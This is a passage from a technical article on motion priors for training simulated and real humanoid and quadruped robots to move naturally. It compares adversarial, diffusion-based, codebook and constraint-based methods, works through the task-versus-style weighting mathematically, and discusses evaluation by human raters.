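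A discriminator that receives only poses and speeds has no data on motor effort, so it cannot directly distinguish two robots that pass through the same poses but distribute the work differently among their joints. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the driving work in the legs came from each joint. With AMP, the knee's share fell from 31% to 17%, close to the 14–17% reported for people. The robot looked more human, but it still pushed off from the ankle much less than a person does. The ankle's share doubled, but only to 11%, compared with 40–50% in people.

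*ADP* (adversarial dynamics priors; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the discriminator's inputs to suit a different expectation, that a humanoid should recover when pushed. The discriminator receives the speed of the center of mass, the body's angular momentum, the forces under the feet and which feet touch the ground, over eight successive steps, but no joint poses. It also receives the commanded speed and the robot's current error in following it, so that it can compare the movement with reference motion suited to the command.

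Ordinary motion capture does not supply these quantities, so Lee and colleagues computed their reference motion. An optimizer planned walking, running, turning and sidestepping for a simplified robot, a single rigid body with two feet. The optimizer followed the commanded speed while limiting foot forces and unwanted rotation. For the comparison with AMP, they converted these plans into full-body poses so that both methods learned from the same source.

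They then suddenly pushed a simulated Unitree G1 from four directions, with each push changing its speed by 3 m/s. The table shows how often the robot stayed upright.

| Training | Stayed up |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% |
| AMP, with joint poses and speeds | 73.4% |
| ADP, with all its inputs | 91.4% |
| ADP without foot forces | 82.0% |
| ADP without angular momentum | 45.3% |
| ADP without foot contacts | 30.5% |
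| ADP with one step instead of eight | 28.1% |

The complete set of inputs also cut average recovery time from 4.8 seconds with AMP to 2.5 seconds. One reason may be that a push affects momentum and foot forces before it affects the joints. After a sideways push, the momentum and force measurements reached half their peak deviation within 20 milliseconds, while the joint measurements took 160 milliseconds. The discriminator can therefore lower the reward as soon as the robot starts to lose control of its momentum, even if its pose still looks normal.

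The method is sensitive to the choice of inputs. Removing the foot contacts, a single on-off value for each foot, made ADP much worse than AMP. Adding information can also hurt performance. With a window of 16 steps instead of eight, the robot stayed up only 33.6% of the time. The researchers think the longer window put too much weight on small timing differences between the simplified plans and the full robot.

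When the robot was instead rewarded directly for keeping the same quantities close to their average values in the reference motion, without a discriminator, it stayed up in only 14.1% of trials. So both the learned comparison and its inputs seem to have helped. The main gap in the evidence is that the AMP policy learned from converted plans. High-quality recordings of people might have made it more robust. The tests on a real robot were demonstrations without measured success rates.

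ADP's discriminator has no information about joint poses, so it penalizes an awkward knee bend or a stiff arm only if it disturbs the robot's momentum or footing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't enforce natural-looking joint motion, and suggest combining it with a prior based on poses. That would require reference data for both priors, and motion capture alone supplies only the poses.

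## Reusing a motion prior across tasks

AMP trains a new discriminator with every policy. If a character has learned to walk to a target like a zombie, teaching it to dribble a ball like a zombie requires the zombie recordings again and another round of adversarial training.

Researchers reuse a motion prior across tasks in two ways. Some freeze a model that scores movement and use its score as the style reward for every new policy. Others freeze a controller that has learned to imitate recorded motion, and train each new policy to send it commands.

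### Freezing an AMP discriminator

The simplest option would be to reuse the discriminator from a finished AMP run. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SMP* with 12 movement styles, including one with high knees and one with the arms spread like an airplane's wings. For each style, they used ordinary AMP to train a character to reach a target, then froze the discriminator and used it to train a new policy on the same task. Average style accuracy, as judged by a separate classifier, was 96% with ordinary AMP but only 21% with the frozen discriminators.

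The task return didn't always reveal the problem. In the airplane style, the new policies earned 0.871 of the maximum return, slightly more than policies trained with ordinary AMP, but their style accuracy was zero. The frozen discriminators also became less accurate as the new policies trained, which indicates that the policies were exploiting the discriminators' errors.

A discriminator learns to separate the recordings from the mistakes of one particular policy, so when a new policy makes different mistakes, some of them will score well by accident. Reinforcement learning tends to find and repeat these mistakes. In an ordinary AMP run, the discriminator would soon learn to reject them, but a frozen discriminator no longer learns.

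*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) points out that constant retraining can also make the same movement earn different rewards at different times, because the discriminator keeps lowering its score for whatever the policy currently does. In one of the paper's tests, an AMP policy for stylized walking got visibly worse partway through training.

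### Scoring movement by removing noise

Score-matching motion priors (SMP), the method that Mu and colleagues propose, learn a score from the recordings alone, before any policy exists. The score comes from a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. It works as follows:

1. The program takes ten successive frames of recorded motion and mixes in random noise at one of 50 levels.
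2. A network predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error of its prediction. The network then stays fixed.
3. When a new policy trains, the program takes the last ten frames of the agent's movement and mixes in noise that it has just generated.
4. The network predicts this noise, and the agent earns more reward when the error is small.

The mixing rule is:

noisy clip = √a × clip + √(1 − a) × noise

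Here a is close to 1 at the lowest noise levels and close to 0 at the highest. The network can separate noise from movement only because it has learned what recorded movement looks like. If the agent's knee bends in a way that never appears in the recordings, the network attributes part of the bend to noise, so its prediction is wrong.

The style reward is:

style reward = exp(−w × average of (error / running average error))

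Mu and colleagues set w to 4 for the task of reaching a target. A movement with typical errors then earns about 0.02, and one with a quarter of the typical error earns about 0.37.

At the highest noise levels, the clip is almost pure noise, so the prediction is easy whatever the agent did. At the lowest levels, the score is sensitive to small jitters but unreliable for movement unlike any recording. Earlier projects picked a level at random each time, which made the reward erratic. Mu and colleagues instead average the errors at levels 8, 15 and 22. When they scored one clip 1,024 times, this reduced the variance of the error from 1.14 to about 0.00001. With random levels, characters learning a backflip tended to stand still or fall backward.

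The diffusion model can also generate starting poses for training episodes, whereas AMP takes them from the recordings. The recordings are therefore no longer needed once the model is trained, although some generated poses have intersecting body parts.

Mu and colleagues trained one such prior on recordings of people running and used it for three tasks. The table gives the task return as a share of the maximum.

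| Task | No prior | AMP | Frozen AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and facing in set directions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a target | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The character learned to jump and dodge, although the recordings contain no dodging. A larger model, trained on 20 hours of movement in 100 labeled styles, matched ordinary AMP's style accuracy on the 12 styles above. It can also combine styles, for example the arms of the airplane style with the legs of the high-knees style.

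### A score that sharpens during training

NEAR, Diwan and colleagues' method, also learns from noisy recordings and freezes the result. Its network outputs a single number, the energy, which is higher for movement closer to the recordings (physicists usually use the opposite sign). Unlike SMP, NEAR uses one noise level at a time. It starts with the most blurred version of the energy, which gives useful guidance even when the agent is flailing. When the agent's average return has risen by a set percentage, NEAR switches to a sharper version, and it switches back if the return falls by the same percentage.

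In tests without a task reward, NEAR and AMP both had an average pose error of 0.51 m for walking. NEAR was slightly more accurate for running, and AMP was more accurate on the other four sets of clips. NEAR's walking was smoother, with a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 361 m/s³, compared with 736 for AMP and 130 in the recordings.

NEAR did poorly when trained on only one clip. On a mummy-style walk, its error was 0.66 m, compared with 0.41 m for AMP. Diwan and colleagues suggest that a score like NEAR's has to capture the whole distribution of recorded movement, which is hard with little data, while a discriminator only has to classify. Not all frozen scores have this problem, though. Mu and colleagues tested SMP on six single clips, and its average error was the same as AMP's.

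NEAR's reward still changes with every switch between levels, even when the network is frozen. At the sharper levels, the agent's return often dropped right after a switch. Using one fixed level worked about as well as switching for walking and running, but much worse for holding a one-legged crane pose.

### What a policy can still exploit

Frozen diffusion models gave far better results than frozen discriminators, but a policy could still find movements that the model scores highly and people would reject. Skipping, one of the 12 styles, may be an example. Characters trained to skip using SMP earned a higher task return than those trained using AMP (0.891 vs. 0.875), but their style accuracy was much lower (65% vs. 99%) and varied widely between runs. Mu and colleagues don't explain this result.

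The short clips are another weakness. SMP scores ten frames at a time, and NEAR scores the transition from one frame to the next. Diwan and colleagues found that policies tended to get stuck in poor solutions when the recordings contained the same transition in both directions. A plausible reason is that an agent can rock back and forth between two poses while every step matches a recording.

Mu and colleagues also report mode collapse, the problem described earlier for AMP, and say it gets worse with larger datasets. A character that repeats one movement can score well on every clip and still look odd after a minute. For their real robot, they supplemented the score with penalties for abrupt changes in action and for the robot touching itself.

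Both projects measured success with classifiers, position errors or smoothness, so there is little direct evidence on how often people would reject a movement that a frozen model accepts.

### Matching the prior to the situation

A frozen score estimates whether a movement is plausible, but a plausible movement may not suit the task. Walking to a nearby target is sensible, but it is slow if the target is far away. If the target is behind the character, the character should turn first. A single prior gives the same guidance in all these cases, and it favors the movements that are most common in the recordings.

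*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias by duplicating the walking clips in AMP's data. With 100 copies of each clip, the return for reaching a target fell by 11.5% with AMP and by 2.8% with the paper's context-aware version.

Their method learns a relevance score R for each pairing of a situation and a movement. If a movement leads to a better return than the policy usually gets in that situation, training raises R for the pair. A second objective keeps the scores tied to movement that appears in the recordings. Each recording then gets a weight:

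weight = exp(α × R) / average of exp(α × R) over all recordings

The constant α sets how strongly relevance affects the weights. A small added network, called an adapter, trains on the weighted clips and corrects the original prior's output for the current situation. Nobody has to label or sort the clips. By the end of training, most of the weight went to long walking clips when the target was nearby and in front of the character, and to fast running clips when it was distant.

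| Task | AMP | AMP with context | SMP | SMP with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 408 | 467 | 376 | 437 |
| Moving and facing in set directions | 299 | 480 | 496 | 512 |
| Following a path | 184 | 302 | 252 | 268 |
| Dodging a ball | 424 | 458 | 447 | 471 |
| Dribbling a ball | 319 | 456 | 458 | 466 |

The adapter raised the task return in every case, usually by more for AMP than for SMP. SMP also compared less favorably with AMP in the table than in Mu and colleagues' own tests. AMP did better than SMP at reaching a target and nearly as well at dodging, where Mu and colleagues had found SMP to be much better. The two projects used different recordings, so SMP's advantage may depend on the data.

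Unlike a frozen prior, the adapter has to be trained again for each task, and it needs the recordings to do so. It also makes the prior depend on the task reward, since movements that earn a high return get more weight. This could favor effective movement over natural movement. Mo and colleagues report better task performance but leave direct evaluation of motion quality to future work, so their results don't show whether the movement still looks natural.

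### Choosing from a fixed set of movements

A designer can constrain the agent's actions instead of its reward. Adversarial skill embeddings (ASE, 2022), an early method of this kind in animation, learned a continuous space of skills from unsorted motion clips. A controller for a new task could then select skills from that space instead of learning to move from scratch.

In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation*, Belli, Modugno and colleagues (2026) use a list of discrete codes to do something similar for a Unitree G1 humanoid. They first trained a motion tracker on 27 clips of walking, running, sprinting, jumping, and falling and getting up. They then trained a second model to copy the tracker's actions.

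This second model has two encoders, which are networks that summarize their inputs as a list of numbers. One receives only the state of the robot's body. The other also receives the reference motion. The difference between their outputs represents what the reference motion adds, and the model approximates this difference with entries from a codebook. The codebook has eight stages of 1,024 entries each. The model picks one entry per stage, with each stage correcting the error left by the ones before it, and adds them up. A decoder turns the result into joint targets:

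action = decoder(body state, body code + sum of eight codebook entries)

The copy was almost exact. Its average position error when following clips was 62.2 mm, compared with 62.4 mm for the tracker.

For a new task, the researchers discard the encoder that needs a reference motion and freeze the rest. The new policy picks eight codebook entries 50 times a second. With the codebook switched off, the robot still balanced and wandered about, standing, walking and sometimes running, so the frozen parts already contain basic locomotion and the new policy only has to learn how to direct it.

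The same frozen model worked for three tasks in simulation. The robot fell in 2.1% of 30-second runs when following speed commands and in 4.2% of runs when moving between targets. A third policy recovered from about 98% of the falls that hard pushes caused.

Eight choices from 1,024 entries give the policy about 10^24 combinations. With only two stages, the set was too small, and the robot barely moved when commanded to run at 3 m/s. It reached 2.88 m/s with three stages and 2.95 m/s with five, which also made it run more naturally. Using all eight stages gave slightly worse tracking and more abrupt actions than using five.

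### Unnatural sequences of natural pieces

When a tracker follows a recording, the codes occur in an order that makes sense for a moving body, but a new policy can choose them in any order. It might switch from a code used in running to one used in turning and back within a few hundredths of a second. The tracker might have taken any one of the resulting actions, but nobody moves in that sequence. If the task reward has no term for smoothness, it is still underspecified in the same way, except that the policy now chooses codes instead of joint angles.

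*NaP-Control* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports problems of this kind with PULSE, a method that compresses human movement into a continuous space of codes. A policy using PULSE completed nearly every task but moved with noticeable jitter. When the task was to sit on a sofa, the simulated character twisted its upper body severely to get its pelvis into the right place.

In their own method, the policy chooses longer pieces of motion. A frozen diffusion model generates the next four or eight actions together, based on recent movement, and the policy selects the model's starting noise. The table compares the two methods.

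| Task | Jerk, PULSE (m/s³) | Jerk, NaP-Control (m/s³) | Success, PULSE | Success, NaP-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a distant goal | 2,594 | 1,266 | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Reaching with one hand | 3,631 | 1,146 | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Following speed commands | 2,273 | 752 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sitting on a sofa | 1,373 | 491 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Reaching a distant goal on uneven ground | 2,830 | 1,788 | 96.6% | 86.0% |

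Longer pieces made the movement much smoother but reduced control. The average error in following speed commands rose from 0.05 to 0.18 m/s, and the character failed more often on uneven ground, where it has to react quickly.

The policy also oscillated visibly when Belli and colleagues ran it on a real G1. The simulated robot moved more smoothly, so differences between the simulator and the hardware may be part of the cause.

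### Frozen scores and fixed movements compared

| | Frozen score | Fixed set of movements |
|---|---|---|
| Training the prior | Up to 5 hours on one graphics card (Mu and colleagues) | 36,000 training rounds (Belli and colleagues) |
| Training each new policy | 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for AMP (Mu and colleagues) | 4,500 to 9,000 rounds (Belli and colleagues) |
| Freedom to depart from the recordings | Any movement is possible, but unfamiliar ones earn less | Only movements that the frozen controller can produce |
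| Typical failure | Repeating a few behaviors, or finding movement that the score wrongly accepts | Jitter and odd combinations of codes |

Freezing a score removes the need to store the recordings, sort them by style or train a discriminator for each task, but it doesn't necessarily save computing time. In the example in the table, a policy took almost twice as long to train with SMP as with AMP, because the diffusion model covers 100 styles and is larger than a discriminator for one style.

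A fixed set of movements should save training time, because a new policy doesn't have to learn to balance. Belli and colleagues trained their task policies in far fewer rounds than their tracker, but they did not train policies for the same tasks without the codebook, so the size of the saving is unknown. The frozen controller has to keep running on the robot after training, whereas a score is no longer needed.

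A frozen score is probably better when the task needs movement that the recordings lack, as dodging did. A fixed set gives a stronger guarantee about each action, but it can lose detail. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) lists this loss as a weakness of continuous code spaces like the one in PULSE. A designer could also combine the two approaches by using a frozen score to penalize unnatural sequences of codes, but this would work only if the score covered enough frames at a time to detect them.

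## Weighing the task against the prior

With any prior, the designer must decide how much weight to give it relative to the task. The robot may vibrate its way forward if the weight is too low, while a character told to run may stroll if it is too high. When the prior is a probability distribution over behaviors, an exact formula gives the result of each choice of weight, and most of what it shows also applies to weighted sums of rewards.

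### The formula for a probabilistic prior

Suppose the prior gives each behavior y a probability p(y), and the policy produces the behaviors with probabilities q(y). The designer wants the policy that maximizes:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(q, p)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the prior:

KL(q, p) = sum over y of q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β, a positive number, sets the price of moving away. The best policy is:

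q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) over all behaviors, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs no calculus. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives reward(y) = β × log[q\*(y) / p(y)] + β × log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves:

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(q, q\*)

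The policy cannot change the first part. The second part lowers the objective unless q equals q\*, so q\* is the best policy.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as keeping the original policy while "exponentially tilting it by the reward". The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(reward / β) in place of the evidence. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives the objective this way, by assuming that the more reward a movement earns, the more likely it is to be part of an optimal run.

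As an invented example, suppose a robot has only two gaits. The natural one has a prior probability of 0.99 and earns a reward of 10. The vibrating one has a prior probability of 0.01 and earns 10.5. The odds in favor of the natural gait are:

odds = (0.99 / 0.01) × exp((10 − 10.5) / β) = 99 × exp(−0.5 / β)

| β | Odds for the natural gait | Share of vibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 to 1 | 1.1% |
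| 1 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.0045 to 1 | 99.6% |

If both gaits earned 10, the odds would be 99 to 1 against vibration at every value of β. A prior therefore breaks ties even when its weight is tiny. It also outweighs differences in reward that are small compared with β. Vibration becomes the more likely gait once its advantage in reward exceeds β × log(99), or about 4.6β.

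Making the prior more lopsided increases the reward advantage vibration needs, but only slowly. If the prior favored the natural gait by 9,900 to 1, vibration would need an advantage of 9.2β, only twice as much. But if the prior probability of vibration is exactly zero, no reward can produce it.

A walking robot chooses an action many times a second, and the reward for one action may come much later. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the same formula holds at each step if the immediate reward is replaced by the best achievable total of future rewards minus future KL penalties. A gait that gains 0.01 per step gains 10 over a 1,000-step episode, but the penalty also adds up if each step departs from the prior.

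### The trade-off in a weighted sum

Most of the motion priors described so far supply a score to add to the task reward, not a probability. The two approaches are closely related. Expanding the KL term gives:

objective = expected value of [reward + β × log p(y)] + β × entropy of q

Entropy measures how varied the policy's behavior is. A KL penalty is therefore a weighted sum in which the style score is log p(y), plus a bonus for variety. Without the bonus, the best policy always picks the behavior with the highest total. In the example, at β = 1 the natural gait totals 9.99 and the vibrating gait 5.89. At β = 0.1 the totals are 10.00 and 10.04, so the best policy picks the vibrating gait. The policy switches at the same point as before, but abruptly instead of gradually.

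In any weighted sum, an agent gains by departing from the style when:

task weight × task gain > style weight × style loss

The gain and loss are totals over the episode, so a short departure from the prior can be worthwhile if it earns enough task reward later. The ratio of the weights determines how much task reward is needed to offset a loss of style reward. With the equal weights of 0.5 that Peng and colleagues used for AMP, giving up 0.1 of style reward increases the total if it brings more than 0.1 of task reward. With the robot dog's weights of 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, the required gain rises to about 0.19.

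The more accurate speed tracking that Escontrela and colleagues got from vibration added only about 0.04 of task reward per step, or 0.014 after weighting. Vibration would therefore lower the total reward if it reduced the style reward by more than about 0.02, and a discriminator should easily distinguish violent shaking from a dog's trot.

Unlike log p(y), AMP's style reward never falls below zero, so even a movement unlike anything in the recordings reduces the total reward by at most the style weight at each step. A task reward with no upper limit can always outweigh that reduction. A designer who uses this kind of style reward should probably cap the task reward as well.

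Training may not find the behavior that the trade-off rule identifies as having the highest reward. For example, the character that learned only from walking clips walked when the target speed was 5 m/s, although by the rule it should have run. If it walked at 1.5 m/s, its task reward would be about 0.05. Even with a style reward of 0.75 for imitating the clips perfectly, its weighted total would be 0.40. Running at 5 m/s would give a weighted total of 0.50 with no style reward at all.

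A likely reason is that speeding up from 1.5 to 2 m/s, an early step toward running, raises the task reward by only about 0.06, so any larger loss of style reward outweighs the gain. Giving the task more weight might have helped, but adding jogging and running clips removed the conflict between task and style.

### Turning the prior off for some gaits

Different behaviors may need different weights. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pair of humanoid legs with 12 motors to perform five gaits. They used AMP for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, which they describe as periodic gaits where stability matters most. They left it out for running and jumping, on the grounds that it would hold back the large, fast movements these gaits need. Their reward was:

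total reward = (1 − task weight) × style multiplier × style reward + task weight × task reward

| Gait | Style multiplier | Task weight | Training steps to converge | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2,500 | 95% |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2,500 | 97% |
| Stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5,200 | 85% |
| Running | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 96% |
| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 83% |

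Goose-stepping got the strongest prior because the main goal is to reproduce its straight-legged style. Multiplying out the formula gives the style reward an effective weight of 0.18 for goose-stepping and 0.06 for walking. These weights aren't directly comparable to the robot dog's 0.65, because the task reward here is a sum of many terms, one of which has a weight of 25 in goose-stepping.

All five gaits worked on the real robot, so running and jumping did not need AMP. The evidence that AMP would have harmed them is much weaker. Wu and colleagues state in the abstract that selective use beat uniform use on all five gaits, but the training results they present compare goose-stepping with AMP to jumping without it, which can't show what AMP does to either gait. For running, they write only that a strong prior would "likely" have produced something closer to a fast walk.

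Running and jumping also had other priors. The task reward scored how closely the joints followed a hand-written pattern, which was a sine wave for running and a sequence of squat, takeoff, flight and landing for jumping. Running also kept a symmetry term, which the researchers removed for jumping so that the legs could push off unevenly.

The obstacle for highly dynamic gaits may be a lack of reference motion rather than speed or force. Peng and colleagues had recordings of people running and doing backflips, and they used AMP to train characters that ran at 4.5 m/s and did backflips. Wu and colleagues mention that human reference motion for running and jumping is limited. Their advice to weaken or remove the prior for highly dynamic gaits is sensible when the recordings don't cover those gaits. When suitable recordings exist, adding them may work better than lowering the prior's weight.

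### Keeping other terms beside the style reward

Another way to reduce the conflict is to change what the prior favors as the situation changes. *T-GMP* gives its discriminator a map of the ground. It recorded people on eight kinds of terrain, trained a separate expert policy on each, and used about 30 minutes of the experts' movement to train a model that generates reference motion suited to the ground ahead. The table gives the share of simulated crossings that a humanoid completed.

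| Terrain | No style reward | AMP | T-GMP | T-GMP without the foothold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| Narrow beam | 79.7% | 86.7% | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Raised stage | 93.4% | 90.3% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| Stairs, up | 86.3% | 89.1% | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Stairs, down | 85.6% | 82.6% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Slope, up | 92.2% | 93.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Slope, down | 95.3% | 96.1% | 100% | 98.8% |

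On the stage and the downward stairs, ordinary AMP did about three percentage points worse than training without a style reward. A single prior for all terrain may have discouraged the postures these obstacles require. With a prior matched to each terrain, the robot lowered its body on stairs and spread its arms on the beam, and it had the highest success rate on all seven terrains.

Alongside the style reward, the full reward still penalizes joint speed, acceleration, torque, power, abrupt actions and sliding feet. A separate foothold penalty discourages the robot from kicking the edge of a stair or standing half off it. Removing that penalty lowered performance on the downward stairs by almost eight points, so the robot had not learned safe foot placement from the recorded motion alone.

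One set of weights worked for later training runs with little adjustment, which *T-GMP* credits to the style reward. This is plausible, because the prior already favors a gait and the penalties only need to smooth it. But the paper doesn't include an experiment that varies the weights with and without the style reward, so the claim rests on the developers' experience.

### Limits in place of weights

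In a weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for violating any expectation, including those that nobody wants to trade. If a motor breaks above a certain torque, a robot should not exceed that torque to gain a little speed. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state such a requirement as a limit. The algorithm maximizes the reward while keeping a quantity, such as the share of time a motor spends overloaded, below a threshold.

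Setting a limit can produce the same policy as setting a weight. In the two-gait example, a designer could ask for the policy that stays closest to the prior while earning an average reward of 10.25. That policy uses each gait half the time, as does the policy the KL formula gives at β = 0.109. Dymetman proves the general result. A designer who sets a limit specifies the outcome and leaves the algorithm to find the weight, as Huang and colleagues did with their cap on energy use.

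Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained six quadrupeds and a two-legged robot with three reward terms and 11 limits. The rewards were for following commands, keeping torque low and moving smoothly. Some limits capped how often something could happen. For example, joints could be outside their allowed range only 2.5% of the time. Others set bounds on an average in physical units, such as how fast a foot slipped (at most 0.2 m/s) or how high it rose with each step (at least 7 cm).

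To enforce the limits, they added a barrier term to the objective for each one:

barrier = log(limit − cost) / t

The constant t sets how steep the barrier is. Far below the limit, the barrier is almost flat and has little effect on training. It gets steeper as the cost approaches the limit, and shrinking the remaining margin to a hundredth makes the push away from the limit a hundred times as strong. An untrained policy breaks many limits at once, so the program starts with looser limits and tightens them as the policy improves.

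The robots weighed between 11 and 135 kg. Moving to a new one meant adjusting only one reward weight, on torque, and some limits that depend on body size. When the researchers doubled the reward weight on torque or smoothness, the policy changed in the expected direction and still met all 11 limits. In a weighted sum, such a change could have made the policy fail to meet some other expectation. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, a real quadruped's joints were outside their allowed angles, speeds and torques less than 1% of the time.

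The method's barrier settings also need tuning. With two of the other settings the researchers tried, unwanted trunk movement averaged about 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. The limits also describe much of the gait. One specifies when each foot should be on the ground, so the robot trots because the designer specified that gait. The limits made this description easier to enforce, but they did not supply any expectation the designer had left out.

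*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) enforces limits by reducing future reward. Each violation has a termination probability that grows with its size, and the program reduces all reward from that step on by that fraction. Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by half as much as the worst recent violation, and the maximum probability for that limit is 0.25. The termination probability is then 0.125, so the program multiplies the remaining reward by 0.875. Ten such steps in a row reduce later reward to about a quarter of its original value.

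The limits on body collisions and hard impacts had a maximum probability of 1. For the other limits, including torque, the maximum rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which let the robot make mistakes early on and learn to correct them. When the maximum was 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing because the strict limits prevented it from exploring.

They also separated safety limits from style limits. The style limits, which included keeping the trunk level and the hips close to their normal angle, applied only on flat ground. The table compares this approach with applying the style limits everywhere, using a real quadruped on stairs, a slope and a platform as high as its trunk.

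| Training | Average success | Success on the platform | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style limits everywhere | 34.4% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| Style limits on flat ground, speed as a reward | 79.4% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Style limits on flat ground, speed as a limit | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |

A robot can't keep its trunk level while climbing a tall platform, so a limit that was reasonable on flat ground made the task nearly impossible. If the limit had been a preference instead, the robot would have tilted its trunk once the reward for climbing outweighed that preference. The last row shows that limits can also conflict. When following the commanded speed became a limit too, the robot crossed more obstacles but overloaded its motors more often.

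These results suggest which expectations suit a limit and which suit a preference.

| Expectation | Better as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque and joint range | Limit | The manufacturer supplies a number, and exceeding it can cause damage |
| No collisions with the knees or trunk | Limit | No gain in speed justifies them |
| Level trunk | Limit on flat ground, preference elsewhere | Climbing requires the robot to tilt |
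| Low energy use | Preference, or a limit if the battery sets one | Using less is better at any level |
| Natural movement | Preference | Nobody knows the threshold, and unusual situations call for unusual movement |

A limit on naturalness would be hard to set because a style reward of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, unlike a foot clearance of 7 cm, which means the same thing on any robot. In AMP, the discriminator that produces the style reward changes throughout training. Two gaits can also stay within every limit and still differ in ways people care about, so the designer needs a preference to choose between them.

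## Testing whether the behavior looks natural

After choosing a prior and its weight, a designer still has to test whether the agent moves as people expect. The task return can't show this, because it doesn't measure what the reward leaves out. The vibrating robot dog, for example, followed its speed command better than the one trained on recordings.

Using the prior's score to judge whether movement looks natural is circular, because the policy was trained to raise that score. A high style reward can mean that the movement is natural or that the policy is exploiting an error in the prior. Similarly, a low cost of transport shows that an energy penalty worked, but the robot may still limp.

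A test is independent only if the policy never trained on it. The designer can ask people to watch the agent, use a model trained on other people's judgments, calculate physical measures such as foot sliding, or try the policy on a real robot.

### Meta Motivo

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests with human raters. They trained Meta Motivo, a single policy that controls a simulated humanoid and can attempt new tasks without further training.

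The policy receives a code, a list of numbers that specifies what to do. A network called B turns any body state into a code of the same length. To convert a new reward function into a code, the program samples states from training and calculates:

code = average over sampled states of reward(state) × B(state)

States that earn a lot of reward therefore count most. If the task is to reach a pose, the code is simply B(pose).

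During training, the policy maximizes:

objective = estimated future reward for the code + α × estimated future style reward

The constant α sets the weight of the prior. The style reward comes from a discriminator trained on 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours. Unlike AMP's discriminator, it also receives the code, so the movement has to resemble clips with a similar code, not just any recorded motion.

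The recordings improved task performance as well as style. The same kind of policy trained without them earned only 10% of the reward that task-specific training achieved. The humanoid learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing.

### Comparing it with reward-only training

For comparison, Tirinzoni and colleagues used TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a separate policy from scratch for each task, without recorded motion. The tasks were 45 reward functions, for behaviors such as walking, crouching and raising the arms, and 50 poses to reach. On the reward tasks, Meta Motivo earned on average 61% of TD3's reward.

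The researchers then showed 50 people pairs of videos, one from each method, in random positions and without labels. The raters decided whether each character had done the task. They also chose which was more human-like, and could answer "both" or "neither".

Raters judged Meta Motivo and TD3 about equally successful on the reward tasks, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. Much of TD3's extra reward therefore came from differences that raters did not count as success. In nine further tasks that combined walking with raised arms, Meta Motivo earned 74% of TD3's reward, and about 98% of raters found it more natural.

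On the poses, raters found Meta Motivo more human-like in 69% of cases and TD3 in 6%. It is less clear how well Meta Motivo reached the poses. By the automatic measure, TD3 reached nearly all of them and Meta Motivo about half. Compared with this measure, the raters were more generous to Meta Motivo and stricter with TD3, but the paper is inconsistent about which they thought succeeded more often. The paper reports that it was TD3 in the main text and Meta Motivo in an appendix.

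Meta Motivo's results also varied by task. It earned 87% of TD3's reward for locomotion, but 48% for crawling, 38% for jumping and 16% for a handstand. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it struggled with movement on the ground and sometimes moved unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing. Raters sometimes called it human-like on tasks they thought it had failed, so rating naturalness can't replace asking whether it succeeded.

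### How the prior completed vague rewards

Tirinzoni and colleagues also wrote some deliberately vague rewards, modeled on how a person might describe a task. For running, the reward was 1 when the squared horizontal speed was above 2 (about 1.4 m/s) and 0 otherwise. It had no term for direction or gait. Meta Motivo ran forward, probably because most of the recorded runners did.

Another reward required the humanoid to move at a walking speed with its left wrist above 1.2 m. The most complex one required it to stand still and upright with its right ankle above a set height, either 0.5 or 1.2 m. Raising the ankle above 1.2 m would have satisfied both versions, but Meta Motivo used a different posture for each. The researchers described TD3's movements on the vague rewards as completely unnatural.

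The evidence for these examples is video frames rather than ratings, but the examples illustrate how a prior fills in an underspecified reward with what the people in the recordings usually did. That is a good guess at what someone means by "run", but it would be wrong for someone who wanted the humanoid to run backward.

### What the ratings leave open

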